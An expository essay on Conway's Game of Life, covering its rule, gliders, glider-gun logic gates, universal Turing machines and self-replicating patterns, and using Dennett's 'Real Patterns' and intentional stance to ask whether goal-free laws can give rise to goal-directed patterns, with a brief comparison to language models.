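# Conway's Game of Life: a rule without goals and the goal-directed patterns it can run

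## The Game of Life and the question it raises about goals

The Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each either live or dead, that all change together, step by step, according to one short rule. John Horton Conway, a mathematician at Cambridge, devised it, and Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in his October 1970 *Scientific American* column on recreational mathematics. It gets its name from its resemblance to the rise and fall of a society of living things. *The Game of Life, Part I* (Gardner, 1970) calls it a solitaire pastime. A person sets down some live cells, applies the rule repeatedly, and watches what happens to them, with no way to win or lose.

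Philosophers took up the Game of Life because it raises, in an unusually clear form, the question of whether something can have goals if the law it runs under has none. The rule has no goals, yet some patterns on the grid travel, others destroy patterns that run into them, and very large assemblies of patterns can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Human beings seem to show that laws without goals can produce things with goals, since the laws of physics have no aims and people plainly do. A doubter can always reply that physics is hard and brains are only partly understood, so people's aims may come from something that physics leaves out. That reply isn't available for Life, because its rule accounts for every cell of whatever a pattern does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett emphasizes this in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he describes the grid as having no hidden variables and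 a single law as its entire physics. Writers on artificial intelligence have since asked a similar question about language models, which learn to predict text and can then produce text about people who want things.

### The rule

Life is a cellular automaton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* lists the features these systems share: a lattice of identical cells, a finite set of states for each cell, a next state that depends only on nearby cells, and time that advances in discrete steps. John von Neumann began the subject in the 1940s, when he wanted to show that a machine could build a copy of itself. His automaton needed 29 states per cell, and the self-copying configuration took up about 200,000 cells. Conway wanted something much simpler. A Life cell has two states, and its neighbours are the eight cells that touch it, corners included.

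The rule has three parts:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other dead cell stays dead.

Dennett packs the same law into fewer words. With two live neighbours a cell keeps its present state, with three it is live next whatever it was before, and with any other number it is dead. Physicists and mathematicians prefer to write a function, as Astore, Frery and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane*, do. Let $c_t(x)$ be 1 if cell $x$ is live at step $t$ and 0 if it is dead, and let $N$ be the number of its live neighbours at that step. Then

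$$c_{t+1}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t(x)=1 \text{ and } N \in \{2,3\} \\ 1 & \text{if } c_t(x)=0 \text{ and } N=3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A cell and its eight neighbours have two states each, so the whole rule can also be written as a table with $2^9 = 512$ entries. In 140 of them, the cell is live in the next generation.

The smallest pattern that keeps changing is the blinker, a row of three live cells. Counting the live neighbours of every cell in and around it gives its next state. Live cells are in bold.

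| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row above | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Blinker's row | 1 | **1** | **2** | **1** | 1 |
| Row below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In a row of three live cells, the two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below it each have three live neighbours, so they come to life. Dead cells with two live neighbours stay dead, because two neighbours can keep a cell alive but cannot bring one to life. The result is a column of three, which the same rule turns back into a row one step later. At each step two cells die, two others come to life and the middle one stays alive, which looks like a bar rotating.

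All births and deaths must happen at once. If someone playing by hand removed the left end cell before looking at the rest, the cell above the middle would have two live neighbours instead of three. It would not come to life, and the blinker would be gone. Gardner passes on Conway's advice for players using a board and two colours of counter, which is to mark every death and birth and check them before changing the board.

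### Block, glider, gun and eater

Four live cells in a two-by-two square make a block. Each has three live neighbours, so all four survive. No cell outside the block touches more than two of them, so none comes to life. A block therefore stays unchanged unless something else reaches it. Conway called patterns like this "still lifes".

The glider has five live cells, and it travels. Here are five successive states in the same four-by-four window, with `#` for a live cell:

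```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

At step 4 the original shape is back, one cell to the right and one cell down. Cells cannot move, and none of the five that were live at the start has stayed live throughout. The shape keeps reappearing in a new place, and in an empty region it will keep doing so forever. Conway called one cell per step the "speed of light", because the rule connects only cells that touch, so no influence can spread faster. A glider travels at a quarter of that speed, and according to Gardner, Conway proved that nothing can travel diagonally any faster.

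A glider gun stays in one place and emits gliders. Conway had conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and he offered fifty dollars to whoever proved or disproved this by the end of 1970. In November, a group at MIT led by Bill Gosper won the prize with a glider gun. Its first glider appears at step 15 and another follows every 30 steps, according to the *Conway's Game of Life* page on LifeWiki, a reference site that Life hobbyists maintain. Each glider adds five live cells to the grid, so the population grows without limit.

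The eater is a seven-cell still life, so it does not change when left alone, but it can destroy gliders. When a glider strikes it in the right place, live cells briefly fill the gap between them. This bridge then dies of overcrowding, and part of each pattern dies with it. The eater's remaining cells grow back into an eater, while the glider's die out. Recovery takes four steps. LifeWiki's *Eater 1* also lists blinkers and some larger travelling patterns among the things the eater can absorb. Dennett says that statements about what patterns do need a "usually". A stray bit of debris in the wrong place can wreck an eater, whereas the rule has no exceptions.

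People who watched the grid gave patterns names such as "gun" and "eater". Engineers of Life patterns place guns and eaters deliberately as parts, but gliders also form where nobody put them. Gardner reports an early experiment in which Robert Wainwright placed 4,800 live cells at random in a 120 by 120 field and followed it for 450 steps. The density fell from a third to a sixth, and 42 short-lived gliders formed along the way. Most random fields end up as what Life hobbyists call ash, a scatter of still lifes and small oscillators such as blocks and blinkers, with a few gliders escaping outwards.

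It is hard to guess from the starting pattern how long that will take. Conway followed one five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, for 460 steps without seeing it settle. It settles after 1,103 steps, having sent off six gliders and left behind eight blocks, four blinkers and a few other pieces of debris. Anyone can compute this outcome exactly, but nobody knows how to predict it just by looking at the five cells.

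### What "goal-free" means

The rule is deterministic, so each grid has exactly one successor, and anyone who knows the present state and applies the rule correctly can work out any later state. Earlier states cannot always be recovered, because different grids can have the same successor. For example, a grid with a single live cell and a grid with none both lead to an empty grid.

The rule is also local and the same everywhere. When a glider is heading toward an eater, the eater's cells follow the same 512-entry table as cells in an empty part of the grid, and the table has no special entries for gliders or eaters. As long as no cell lies next to both patterns, each develops exactly as it would if the other did not exist.

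A law or a predictor is *goal-free* here if it neither represents an outcome nor selects for one. Life's rule fits this definition because a cell's next state depends only on the present states of the cell and its eight neighbours. No entry in the rule table refers to a later state or to the grid as a whole, and no step compares possible futures and keeps the best. Gardner reports a contrast with chess drawn by Arthur Burks, who edited the early papers on cellular automata. Chess can be treated as a cellular automaton with complicated neighbourhoods and transition rules, but it has players, who choose among alternative next states and try to be first to reach a winning one. In Life, each state of the grid has only one possible next state, and no state counts as a win.

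Conway experimented for a long time before he settled on these numbers. He wanted a rule under which no starting pattern had a simple proof of unlimited growth, some patterns nonetheless seemed to grow for ever, and some simple ones kept changing for a long time before they died or settled. Those aims explain why people study this rule, but they play no part in how it works. Astore and colleagues count 262,144 rules of the same general type, which differ only in the numbers of live neighbours that bring a cell to life or keep it alive. If someone had picked Conway's rule from these at random, its gliders would move in the same way.

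Any system can be described as maximising something if one picks the right quantity, so describing Life's rule this way does not show that it pursues a goal. For example, let $U$ be 1 for the exact history that the rule produces from a given start and 0 for every other history. The grid then always maximises $U$. A similar $U$ can be defined for a falling stone, or for HighLife, a variant of Life in which a dead cell with six live neighbours also becomes live. One must already know what the system does to write $U$ down, so $U$ adds no prediction. Since such a $U$ exists for any behaviour, the description also rules nothing out.

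A claim that a system has a goal is meaningful only if we can state the goal separately from the system's behaviour and the claim could turn out to be false. The claim that a chess program tries to win meets that condition, because it would be false of a program that kept passing up checkmates it had already found. A programmer could also reverse the program's score so that it tried to lose, and the otherwise unchanged code would choose very different moves. The Life rule has no score to reverse, so a programmer could only replace it with a different rule.

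Many random starting fields in the Game of Life settle into much the same kind of debris, called ash. Arrangements keep changing until they reach ones that repeat themselves, so after enough steps mostly repeating ones are left. This process involves no preference for quiet, but a definition of goal-directedness based only on how many starting points lead to how few outcomes may have trouble excluding ash. The law itself has no goals, but that does not settle whether we should call a large and intricate pattern running under it goal-directed, just as physics having no goals does not settle whether people have plans.

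### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers. Its input is text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is the probability, for each token in its vocabulary, that this token comes next. In training, a program runs the model over an enormous quantity of mostly human writing and gradually adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The adjustment does not depend on whether a passage is true or whether anyone in it gets what they want. To produce new text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and applies the model again to the longer text. The resulting text is called a *rollout*. If a rollout begins with a story in which a thief studies the lock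 on a museum door, a good model will often continue with the thief telling her partner which tools she needs, working out a route, and dropping the plan when a guard appears. She speaks and plans, at least in the sense that fictional characters do, although each application of the model produces only the probabilities for a single token. One difference from Life is that the next token is drawn at random, whereas a Life grid has only one next state. Another is that the companies behind commercial assistants train their models further, for helpfulness among other things, so the term *next-token predictor* strictly fits a model only before that later training.

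## Building computers and self-copying machines from Life patterns

A chess program has a goal in a sense that the Life rule does not. Building a computer out of live cells and running the right program on it might therefore be enough to produce a goal-directed pattern. Life engineers have built several such computers, most of which use gliders to carry signals.

### Logic from colliding gliders

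A gun emits gliders at fixed intervals, so its stream has evenly spaced slots. Each slot can carry one bit, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that meet at a right angle with suitable timing destroy each other and leave nothing behind. If a gun's unbroken stream crosses an input stream in this way, each glider in the input removes one of the gun's gliders, and each gap lets one through. The gun's stream comes out as the opposite of the input, so the crossing is a NOT gate.

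An AND gate needs one gun and two crossings. *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (Rendell, 2014) describes Conway's version, in which the gun's stream crosses input B and then input A. At the first crossing, the gun's gliders survive only in the slots where B has a gap. At the second, a glider in A survives only where B has already removed the gun's glider, so A's stream leaves the gate with a glider exactly where A and B both had one.

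| A | B | Gun's stream after crossing B | A's stream after the second crossing (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | glider | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | gap | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | glider | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | gap | 1 |

When both inputs are 0, the gun's glider flies on, so the engineer puts an eater in its path. The gun's stream can also be used to make an OR gate. After crossing both inputs, it has a glider only where A and B are both 0, so passing it through a NOT gate gives A OR B. With these gates an engineer can build a circuit for any truth table.

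Routing signals between gates takes more care than building the gates. Gosper's gun fires every 30 steps, and two streams that dense cannot cross without collisions, so Conway thinned them to one glider every 60 steps. A collision also uses up the glider that carried the bit, so a circuit that needs the same bit in two places must copy it first. Conway put data in only one slot out of ten and used the gliders in the other slots to make the copies. In the mid-1980s David Buckingham and Mark Niemiec built an adder from glider collisions. It adds binary numbers of any length, starting with the lowest digit, and takes 900 steps to add 14 and 3.

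### Storing a number as a distance

Rendell's machines keep their instruction tables in closed loops of circulating gliders. Each loop has room for eight gliders, which take 240 steps to go round. A loop's capacity is fixed, but a general-purpose computer needs unlimited storage. Conway solved this by representing a number as a block's distance along a diagonal from a fixed home position. The grid has no edge, so the number can be arbitrarily large.

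A small group of gliders can shift a block diagonally, so the block's distance from a home position can represent a number. Conway's original method took 30 gliders to move the block three cells. Dean Hickerson's 1990 sliding block memory needs only two gliders to pull the block one cell towards home, which subtracts one, and three to push it one cell away, which adds one. During each subtraction, another glider crosses the pattern. If the block has reached zero, the reaction destroys that glider, and its absence signals zero.

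In *Winning Ways* (1982), written with Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy, Conway showed that adding one, subtracting one and testing for zero are enough for any computation. The standard he had to meet was the Turing machine, a model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a finite table. For each combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction the head moves. It is generally agreed that for anything an algorithm can compute, there is a Turing machine that can compute it.

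Two symbols, 0 and 1, are enough for the tape. Everything to the left of the head then forms a binary number $L$ and everything to the right forms a number $R$, each with its lowest digit next to the head. If the machine writes $w$ and moves right, then the new numbers and the new symbol $s$ under the head are

$$L' = 2L + w, \qquad s = R \bmod 2, \qquad R' = \lfloor R/2 \rfloor.$$

If the tape to the right of the head begins 1, 1 and is then blank, $R = 3$. After the head moves right, it is over a 1 and $R' = 1$. Counters can do this arithmetic with the three operations above. For instance, a machine can double a number by repeatedly subtracting one from it until it reaches zero, adding two to a spare counter each time. Logic gates implement the finite table and blocks store the numbers, so a finite Life pattern can simulate any Turing machine.

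Conway proved that such a pattern exists without assembling one. In 2002, Paul Chapman built a counter machine with 240,000 live cells in a rectangle of 3,800 by 18,860. It can simulate any other counter machine, but it took a little over 32.5 million steps to compute 1 + 1. It is slow partly because it encodes lists as single numbers. Jeremy Kun explains this method in his sketch of the universality proof on his mathematics blog. One counter can hold four numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ as $2^a3^b5^c7^d$, and a machine recovers them by repeated division. These products grow very quickly, and Rendell says that Chapman's machine starts to take too long once the program it simulates has more than three or four instructions.

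### Rendell's Turing machines

Rendell wanted a machine whose answer a viewer could read off the grid, so he built a Turing machine directly. His first, from 2000, has three states and three symbols, so its table has nine entries. Its tape is two stacks, one for each side of the head. The last symbol put on a stack is the first taken off. When the head moves right, the machine pushes a symbol onto the left stack and takes one off the right. Each symbol is a set of gliders trapped between two glider streams. A glider that hits a stream is sent back the way it came, and a gap in the stream lets it out.

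This machine has 36,500 live cells in an area of 1,700 by 1,600 cells, and each of its cycles takes 11,040 steps of Life. Given two 1s on its tape, it replaces them with four 1s in 15 cycles, or 165,600 steps.

The machine from 2000 does only one job. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it from its own tape, as a computer runs whatever software someone installs. Rendell finished one in 2010 with 13 states and 8 symbols. It covers 12,690 by 12,652 cells and takes 18,960 Life steps per cycle. He had it imitate a small machine that doubles a string of three symbols in 29 cycles. The universal machine needs 6,113 cycles to do the same, or almost 116 million Life steps.

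This machine was not strictly universal, because its stacks had a fixed number of cells and its tape was therefore finite. In *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*, Rendell solved the problem with a tape that keeps growing. Two convoys of rakes, travelling patterns that release gliders, move outwards along each stack. Their gliders collide between the convoys and leave still lifes. Later gliders turn some of these into working parts, and a new stack cell joins the end of the tape. The convoys add cells faster than the machine can use them. This version takes 141 million steps to complete the string-doubling computation. Rendell's laptop ran them in 69 seconds using Hashlife, an algorithm that saves time by reusing the futures of regions it has already computed.

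### Patterns that copy themselves

Gliders can build things as well as compute, which raises the problem von Neumann started with when he founded the subject. A machine that contains a full description of itself seems to need a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use one tape in two ways. The machine first follows the instructions on the tape to build the machine it describes, then copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. Self-reproduction is the special case in which the tape describes the constructor itself (Langton 1984, *Self-reproduction in cellular automata*).

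Copying is not impressive in itself, because some rules copy every pattern. Edward Fredkin devised a two-state rule that does this, and the patterns it copies include a photograph of Fredkin. Life's rule does not copy patterns in general, so a pattern that copies itself in Life must use its own parts to do it.

Goucher built a pattern in 2009 that combined a universal computer with a constructor, but according to the Life engineering blog b3s23life, it was so large and slow that nobody ever programmed it to reproduce. Andrew Wade's Gemini followed in 2010. It has 846,278 live cells and two identical halves, with a long stream of gliders running back and forth between them as a tape. According to LifeWiki's *Gemini*, the tape makes each half build its successor and delete its parent. After 33,699,586 steps the whole pattern is back in its original form, 5,120 cells away in one direction and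 1,024 in the other. Gemini travels by rebuilding itself, but there is never more than one Gemini, and it reuses its tape without copying it. Physics Today's *Gamer creates self-replicating mathematical organism* (2010) therefore wrongly described it as a replicator.

Adam Goucher drew that distinction when he announced the 0E0P metacell in cp4space's *Fully self-directed replication* (2018), a post on his blog, and he described the new pattern as the first in Life whose copies can increase without limit. A metacell is a large pattern that behaves like a single cell of some cellular automaton. This one has a state from 0 to 7, where 0 means that no metacell is there at all. It receives the states $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ of its four neighbours as signals, computes

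$$8^3a + 8^2b + 8c + d,$$

and looks up the entry with that number in a table of 4,096 entries to get its new state. If the new state is 0, it destroys itself. Otherwise it builds a copy of itself in every vacant neighbouring place, signals its state to its neighbours, and then destroys itself anyway to make room for the next generation. In Goucher's video of a colony spreading and dying back, each pixel stands for 1,024 by 1,024 cells and each frame took an hour to compute.

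The lookup table determines the rule that the metacells follow, which can be Fredkin's copying rule, HighLife, or Life itself. At the scale of metacells, a region of the Life grid may follow a rule very different from Conway's, although every cell in it still follows Conway's rule.

Michael Simkin's Remini, reported in cp4space's *Self replicator caught on video* (2019), rebuilds itself by the same construction method as the metacell but uses oscillating parts that were available in the 1970s. Hobbyists could have built such patterns much earlier if they had known how. In November 2022 a group of enthusiasts showed how to build any pattern that glider collisions can produce from just 15 gliders in an otherwise empty grid. biggieblog's *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains that the blueprint is stored in the distance between the gliders. A signal bounces between two approaching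 parts, the distance halves on every trip, and the remainder gives the next bit. Building the decoder alone takes about 1.2 million bits, which requires a starting distance of around $2^{1{,}200{,}000}$ cells. No simulator can handle that, so the group's demonstration feeds in most of the bits another way.

The newest self-building pattern starts as a single straight row of cells. LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship* dates the first version to December 1, 2025. A reaction runs along one end of the row, which consists of blinkers at carefully chosen spacings, and throws off travelling patterns that build a tape reader. The reader works through the rest of the row, producing a constructor that rebuilds the row two cells further on. The first row was 3.7 billion cells long and took 133 billion steps to do this. The fifth version, of March 31, 2026, was 544 million cells long and took 15.6 billion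 steps. LifeWiki's *Annelid*, another giant pattern, does not work from a tape in this way. It was completed in June 2026, has 168,807,151 live cells and moves forward every 252 steps.

Even a universal constructor cannot build some Life patterns. Esolang's *Game of Life*, a page on a wiki about unusual programming languages, lists patterns that no earlier grid can lead to, and an oscillator from 2022 that can appear only if it was there from the start.

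### The universality argument

Any program can run on a suitable universal machine in Life, and some programs are goal-directed. Some Life patterns therefore run goal-directed programs, which supports an argument that Life patterns can have goals.

It is very hard to deny that Life patterns can run any program, because Conway proved it and Rendell's machine demonstrates it. The argument requires only that someone could run a serious program this way, even if nobody has. The endless tape hardly matters for playing chess, which is Dennett's own example of what a Life pattern might do. A chess program that looks a few moves ahead uses a limited amount of memory, so a long enough fixed stack would be sufficient.

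Another reply is that the engineers have the goals and their patterns merely carry them out. Kun points out that, with probability 1, an infinite grid with random live cells contains every such machine somewhere, without an engineer. Also with probability 1, it contains copies with a million empty cells on every side. These run undisturbed for at least a million steps, because influence spreads at most one cell per step. This answers the objection in principle, but no one should expect to come across such a machine. If each cell is live with probability one half, the chance that a given rectangle matches Rendell's first machine is 1 in $2^{2{,}720{,}000}$.

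A sceptic would do better to question whether any program is goal-directed. Perhaps a goal requires a body, something to lose, or an understanding of what the symbols stand for, and a chess program has none of these. That is a serious objection, but it applies equally to a chess program on a laptop and the same program running on Life's grid. Anyone who credits the laptop program with a goal needs a reason to treat the grid version differently. The grid's slowness is not such a reason, since running the program on a slower laptop would not remove its goal.

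Accepting both claims still leaves open what follows about the pattern. A program that simulates rain makes nothing wet, but a program that adds numbers really does add them. Trying to win at chess seems closer to adding, because choosing moves for their results depends on which symbols lead to which, and the symbols are really there on the tape. A goal about the grid itself, such as keeping some region empty, would be closer to making rain. The pattern would have to act outside its own tape and keep up with events on the grid, where a glider travels 4,740 cells diagonally during one cycle of Rendell's universal machine.

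With a different tape, the same universal machine could play to lose or do accounts. So the machine itself has no goal, much like the rule, and any goal belongs to the machine together with the program on its tape.

### What no general method can tell

Life can run any program, so a limit on what anyone can find out about programs also applies to Life patterns. Turing proved that no method can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a programmer had such a method. She could write a new program that takes the text of any program and uses the method to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If the method's answer is "stops", the new program runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", it stops. When she gives the new program its own text, either answer from the method is wrong, so the method cannot exist.

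The result carries over to Life through Conway's idea of a computer on the grid that would destroy itself completely when its calculation ended, leaving the grid empty. With a general method for predicting whether any starting pattern will die out, one could use such computers to determine whether any program will stop, so no such method can exist. According to Esolang, Rice's theorem also applies. Under this theorem, no general method can detect a property of what a program computes unless all programs have the property or none do. For the same reason, no general method can determine whether a pattern will ever run a program that plays legal chess.

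This limit applies to questions about whether a pattern will ever do something. The state of any pattern after a billion steps can be computed by running it that long. Even questions about "ever" can be answered for some patterns. A block will stay a block, and Rendell knows what his machines will do because he built them from parts he had tested. Stephen Wolfram, in *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*, describes Life engineering as a search for islands of predictable behaviour in a system that mostly has to run before anyone can know its outcome.

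The 512 entries of the rule table fully specify how Life works, but someone who has memorised them still cannot tell from them which programs the grid will run. Because of this undecidability, we cannot conclude that nothing on the grid could have a goal just because the rule is simple and has none, though undecidability is not evidence that any particular pattern has one.

### What one stray cell can do

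All of these machines assume an otherwise empty grid. A single live cell far from anything else dies at the next step and does no harm. It is a different matter next to a working part. Here a stray cell touches the corner of a block:

```
step 0   step 1
##..     ##..
##..     #.#.
..#.     .#..
```

The corner of the block now has four live neighbours and dies, the stray cell also dies, and two cells come to life beside them. The result is a boat, another still life. If the block stored a number in a counter, the gliders meant to push and pull it now hit a different shape.

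The damage can spread in Gosper's gun. The gun contains two small shuttling patterns, called queen bees, which each leave behind a beehive (a six-cell still life) every time they turn round. A block at each end of the gun clears the beehives away. Rendell notes that a queen bee dies if the beehive is still there when it comes back. A boat in place of the block may well fail to clear the beehive, in which case the gun breaks down into debris and every gate that depended on its stream produces wrong outputs.

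The machines can also fail without outside interference. In a later version of Chapman's counter machine, the signal that prepares an instruction can overtake the slower signal that triggers one. Two instructions then run at once and trigger others, and the errors multiply exponentially. The machine needs a dummy instruction in the right place to prevent this. Timing was a constant problem in early designs, because their reflectors worked only if a glider arrived at the right point in the reflector's cycle. The snark, a reflector found in 2013, changes only while a glider is passing through, so it works whenever the glider arrives. Snarks make machines easier to assemble, but they don't protect them against debris.

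So one misplaced cell could destroy a chess program running on the grid, even if the program had a good reply to every move its opponent made. Some much simpler patterns can recover from damage. The website Play Game of Life describes small spaceships, which David Bell found in 1992, that can run into certain kinds of debris, destroy it and repair their own damaged edge. Replicators have no comparable working ability, but in 2021 Wade made a prototype of a mechanism that might let one clear ash out of its way before it builds. LifeWiki's *Andrew J. Wade* describes the prototype as a plausible demonstration.

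## Dennett's test for when a pattern is real

Someone watching a chess program run on the Life grid might say that it wants to win. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett asks what would make such a remark true and not just useful. He begins with black and white dots on a page, moves on to Life, and ends with people, because he mainly wants to know whether human beliefs exist. He complains that philosophers usually allow only two answers, either that beliefs exist, as viruses do, or that they don't, like banshees.

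Dennett preferred to compare beliefs with centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful simplifications that are strictly false, while Fred Dretske objected that they are real. Dennett answered with another abstract point, the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless. Since abstract objects are easy to define, the harder question is which ones belong in an account of the world.

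### Six frames of dots

Dennett prints six frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which gives a row of five black squares that Dennett calls *bar code*. The program also changes some dots at random, and the amount of this noise varies between frames. In D the squares are almost perfect. In A and C, which have 25 per cent noise, the squares are still visible. F has so much noise that readers have to take Dennett's word for how he made it.

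Dennett resists saying that F contains bar code, even though it came from the same program, because he thinks a pattern must be something that someone could in principle recognise. To make "in principle" exact, he counts the bits needed to send a frame to another person. Sending the colour of every dot in turn, which is the *bit map*, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. D can be described in fewer bits, as ten black dots then ten white throughout, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if nothing shorter than a verbatim copy will reproduce it. Conversely, Dennett counts a pattern in some data as real if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

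That last clause matters more than it seems to. Picking out one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so a plain list of $k$ wrong dots costs $10k$ bits. A cleverer sender numbers all the possible sets of $k$ dots and sends the number of the right set, which costs only

$$\log_2 \binom{900}{k} \text{ bits.}$$

| Wrong dots | Plain list (bits) | Numbered set (bits) |
|---|---|---|
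| 9 (1%) | 90 | 70 |
| 90 (10%) | 900 | 418 |
| 225 (25%) | 2,250 | 725 |
| 360 (40%) | 3,600 | 869 |
| 450 (50%) | 4,500 | 895 |

Either message also has to describe bar code itself and give the number of exceptions, which might take a few dozen bits. If 25 per cent noise means that a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, the plain list is far longer than the bit map for frames A and C, although anyone can see the squares in them. The numbered set still saves about 175 bits. At 50 per cent noise it saves about five, fewer than it takes to state the number of exceptions. So whether bar code is real in a frame depends on the best possible description, and the failure of an inefficient code doesn't show that the pattern isn't real.

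Finding a short description therefore proves that there is a pattern, but failing to find one is little evidence that there isn't, because no general method can work out the length of the shortest description. This limit is closely related to Turing's proof that no general method can decide whether a program will eventually stop.

Dennett explains in a footnote why naming each frame and sending only the letter "F" doesn't get around the test. The sender and receiver need a system that works for any frame, and there are $2^{900}$ possible frames, so a typical name would be as long as the bit map.

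### Two people betting on the same dots

Sometimes people need to know only that a frame is bar code with 25 per cent noise, not which dots are wrong, and sometimes they ignore the noise altogether. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses plain bar code and allows for many mistakes. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is much more complicated but is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time.

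Brown tells Jones that Brown's pattern is real and Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones points out how hard Brown has to work for each prediction. Jones makes more bets, at good odds, and gets at least as rich as Brown. He argues that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

Dennett sides with neither of them. Betting on either pattern beats chance, and which is better to use depends on how much calculation the bettor can do and how serious a mistake would be. Animals differ in the same way. In an example Dennett borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are. Scientists also accept some error for easier calculation when they use Newton's mechanics in place of Einstein's.

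### Three ways to predict a Life grid

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. From the *physical stance*, a predictor uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws that govern it. From the *design stance*, she considers what its parts are for and assumes that they work. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as an agent with beliefs and desires and expects it to act sensibly given them.

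In Life, the physical stance never fails, because the predictor only has to apply the rule to each cell at each step. But this is laborious even for a single glider, since finding its position after 4,000 steps means working out its few live cells and their neighbours 4,000 times.

From the design stance, the predictor knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so she divides 4,000 steps by four and predicts that it will move 1,000 cells. The prediction is wrong if something lies in the way, so she has to check the path or accept the risk. She is also now describing gliders instead of cells. Unlike cells, gliders can move and can be destroyed, for example by an eater.

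Dennett asks in passing whether a glider's motion is real or only apparent, since flashing dots on a screen are a textbook case of apparent motion. Steinhart (2012), in *Ontology in the Game of Life*, takes no side on whether gliders exist but tries to define one exactly. Five live cells in the right shape are not enough, because they are fixed at a single moment and a glider persists. His final definition requires a series of such arrangements in which the rule turns each one into the next and the shapes repeat in a cycle of four. Anyone who talks about gliders can therefore say precisely, in terms of cells, what would make their claims true.

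Dennett introduces the intentional stance with a chess-playing machine. He takes its size from the writer William Poundstone, who estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would need about $10^{13}$ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see it all would see only a hazy glow. If the machine were playing chess against itself, almost nobody could tell by looking at the cells.

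Someone who guessed that the pattern was a computer could work out which groups of gliders stand for which symbols, and then predict it as a Turing machine, one entry of its table at a time. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could do better. She would read the position off the tape, work out White's best move, and predict the stream of gliders that stands for that move.

| What the predictor follows | Work needed to predict one chess move | What can go wrong |
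|---|---|---|
| Cells, under the rule | About $10^{13}$ cells at every step until the move appears | Only slips in applying the rule |
| Gliders, eaters and guns | Every signal in the machine | Debris, or a part that fails |
| Symbols and machine states | Every cycle of the chess program | The same, or misreading a symbol |
| The position and the aim of winning | Thinking about one chess position | All of these, or the program choosing a bad move |

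The intentional stance brings an enormous gain but loses precision. Dennett remarks in a footnote that against a human opponent it usually rules out only about nine-tenths of the legal moves, which leaves about three in a position with thirty. The physical stance would give the right move every time, along with the state of every cell in the machine.

Dennett describes the saving as the difference between finding a move in one's head and calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The saving is much bigger than he supposed, because that number of steps is far too low. Rendell's universal machine took almost 116 million steps just to double a string of three symbols.

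Taking the intentional stance toward a block, by saying that it wants to stay where it is, predicts only that the block will stay. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, a reply to a volume of critics, Dennett (1993) discusses the thermostat as a similar case. He counts it as having beliefs and desires for the same reason that mathematicians count zero as a number, because leaving it out would make the category's boundaries worse. On his view, then, even very simple systems can have beliefs, and the chess machine differs in how much predictive power we lose if we refuse to attribute any to it. Researchers have also tried to define goals formally, without relying on what is convenient for a predictor, and Life patterns are a good test of those definitions.

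### Fewer bits or less work

Applying the dot criterion to Life raises a difficulty that Dennett passes over. The starting grid, the rule and the number of steps already give a very short description of a Life history. Five live cells and a 512-entry table are enough to produce all 1,103 steps of the R pentomino's history, so mentioning gliders would not shorten an exact description of it. If only the length of the description counted, the best pattern in any Life history would normally be the rule itself.

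The words "glider" and "stack" do save bits in describing the starting grid of a large machine. Poundstone's machine takes about $10^{13}$ bits as a bit map, but much of it consists of the same parts repeated at regular intervals, so an engineer could describe it by listing the guns, eaters and snarks and their positions. Mostly, though, higher-level descriptions save work. A predictor could work out the next chess move from the starting grid and the rule, if she had the time. Dennett uses the word "compression" for both kinds of saving, counting bits when he discusses dots and effort when he discusses chess.

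James Ladyman and Don Ross define a real pattern in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, and McAllister (2026) quotes and criticises their definition in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*. Under their definition, a real pattern must support predictions about cases nobody has observed yet. It must also have a description with less "logical depth" than the bit map, where logical depth is roughly the amount of computing needed to produce a result. Finally, no real pattern of lower logical depth may allow a physically possible device to make the same predictions.

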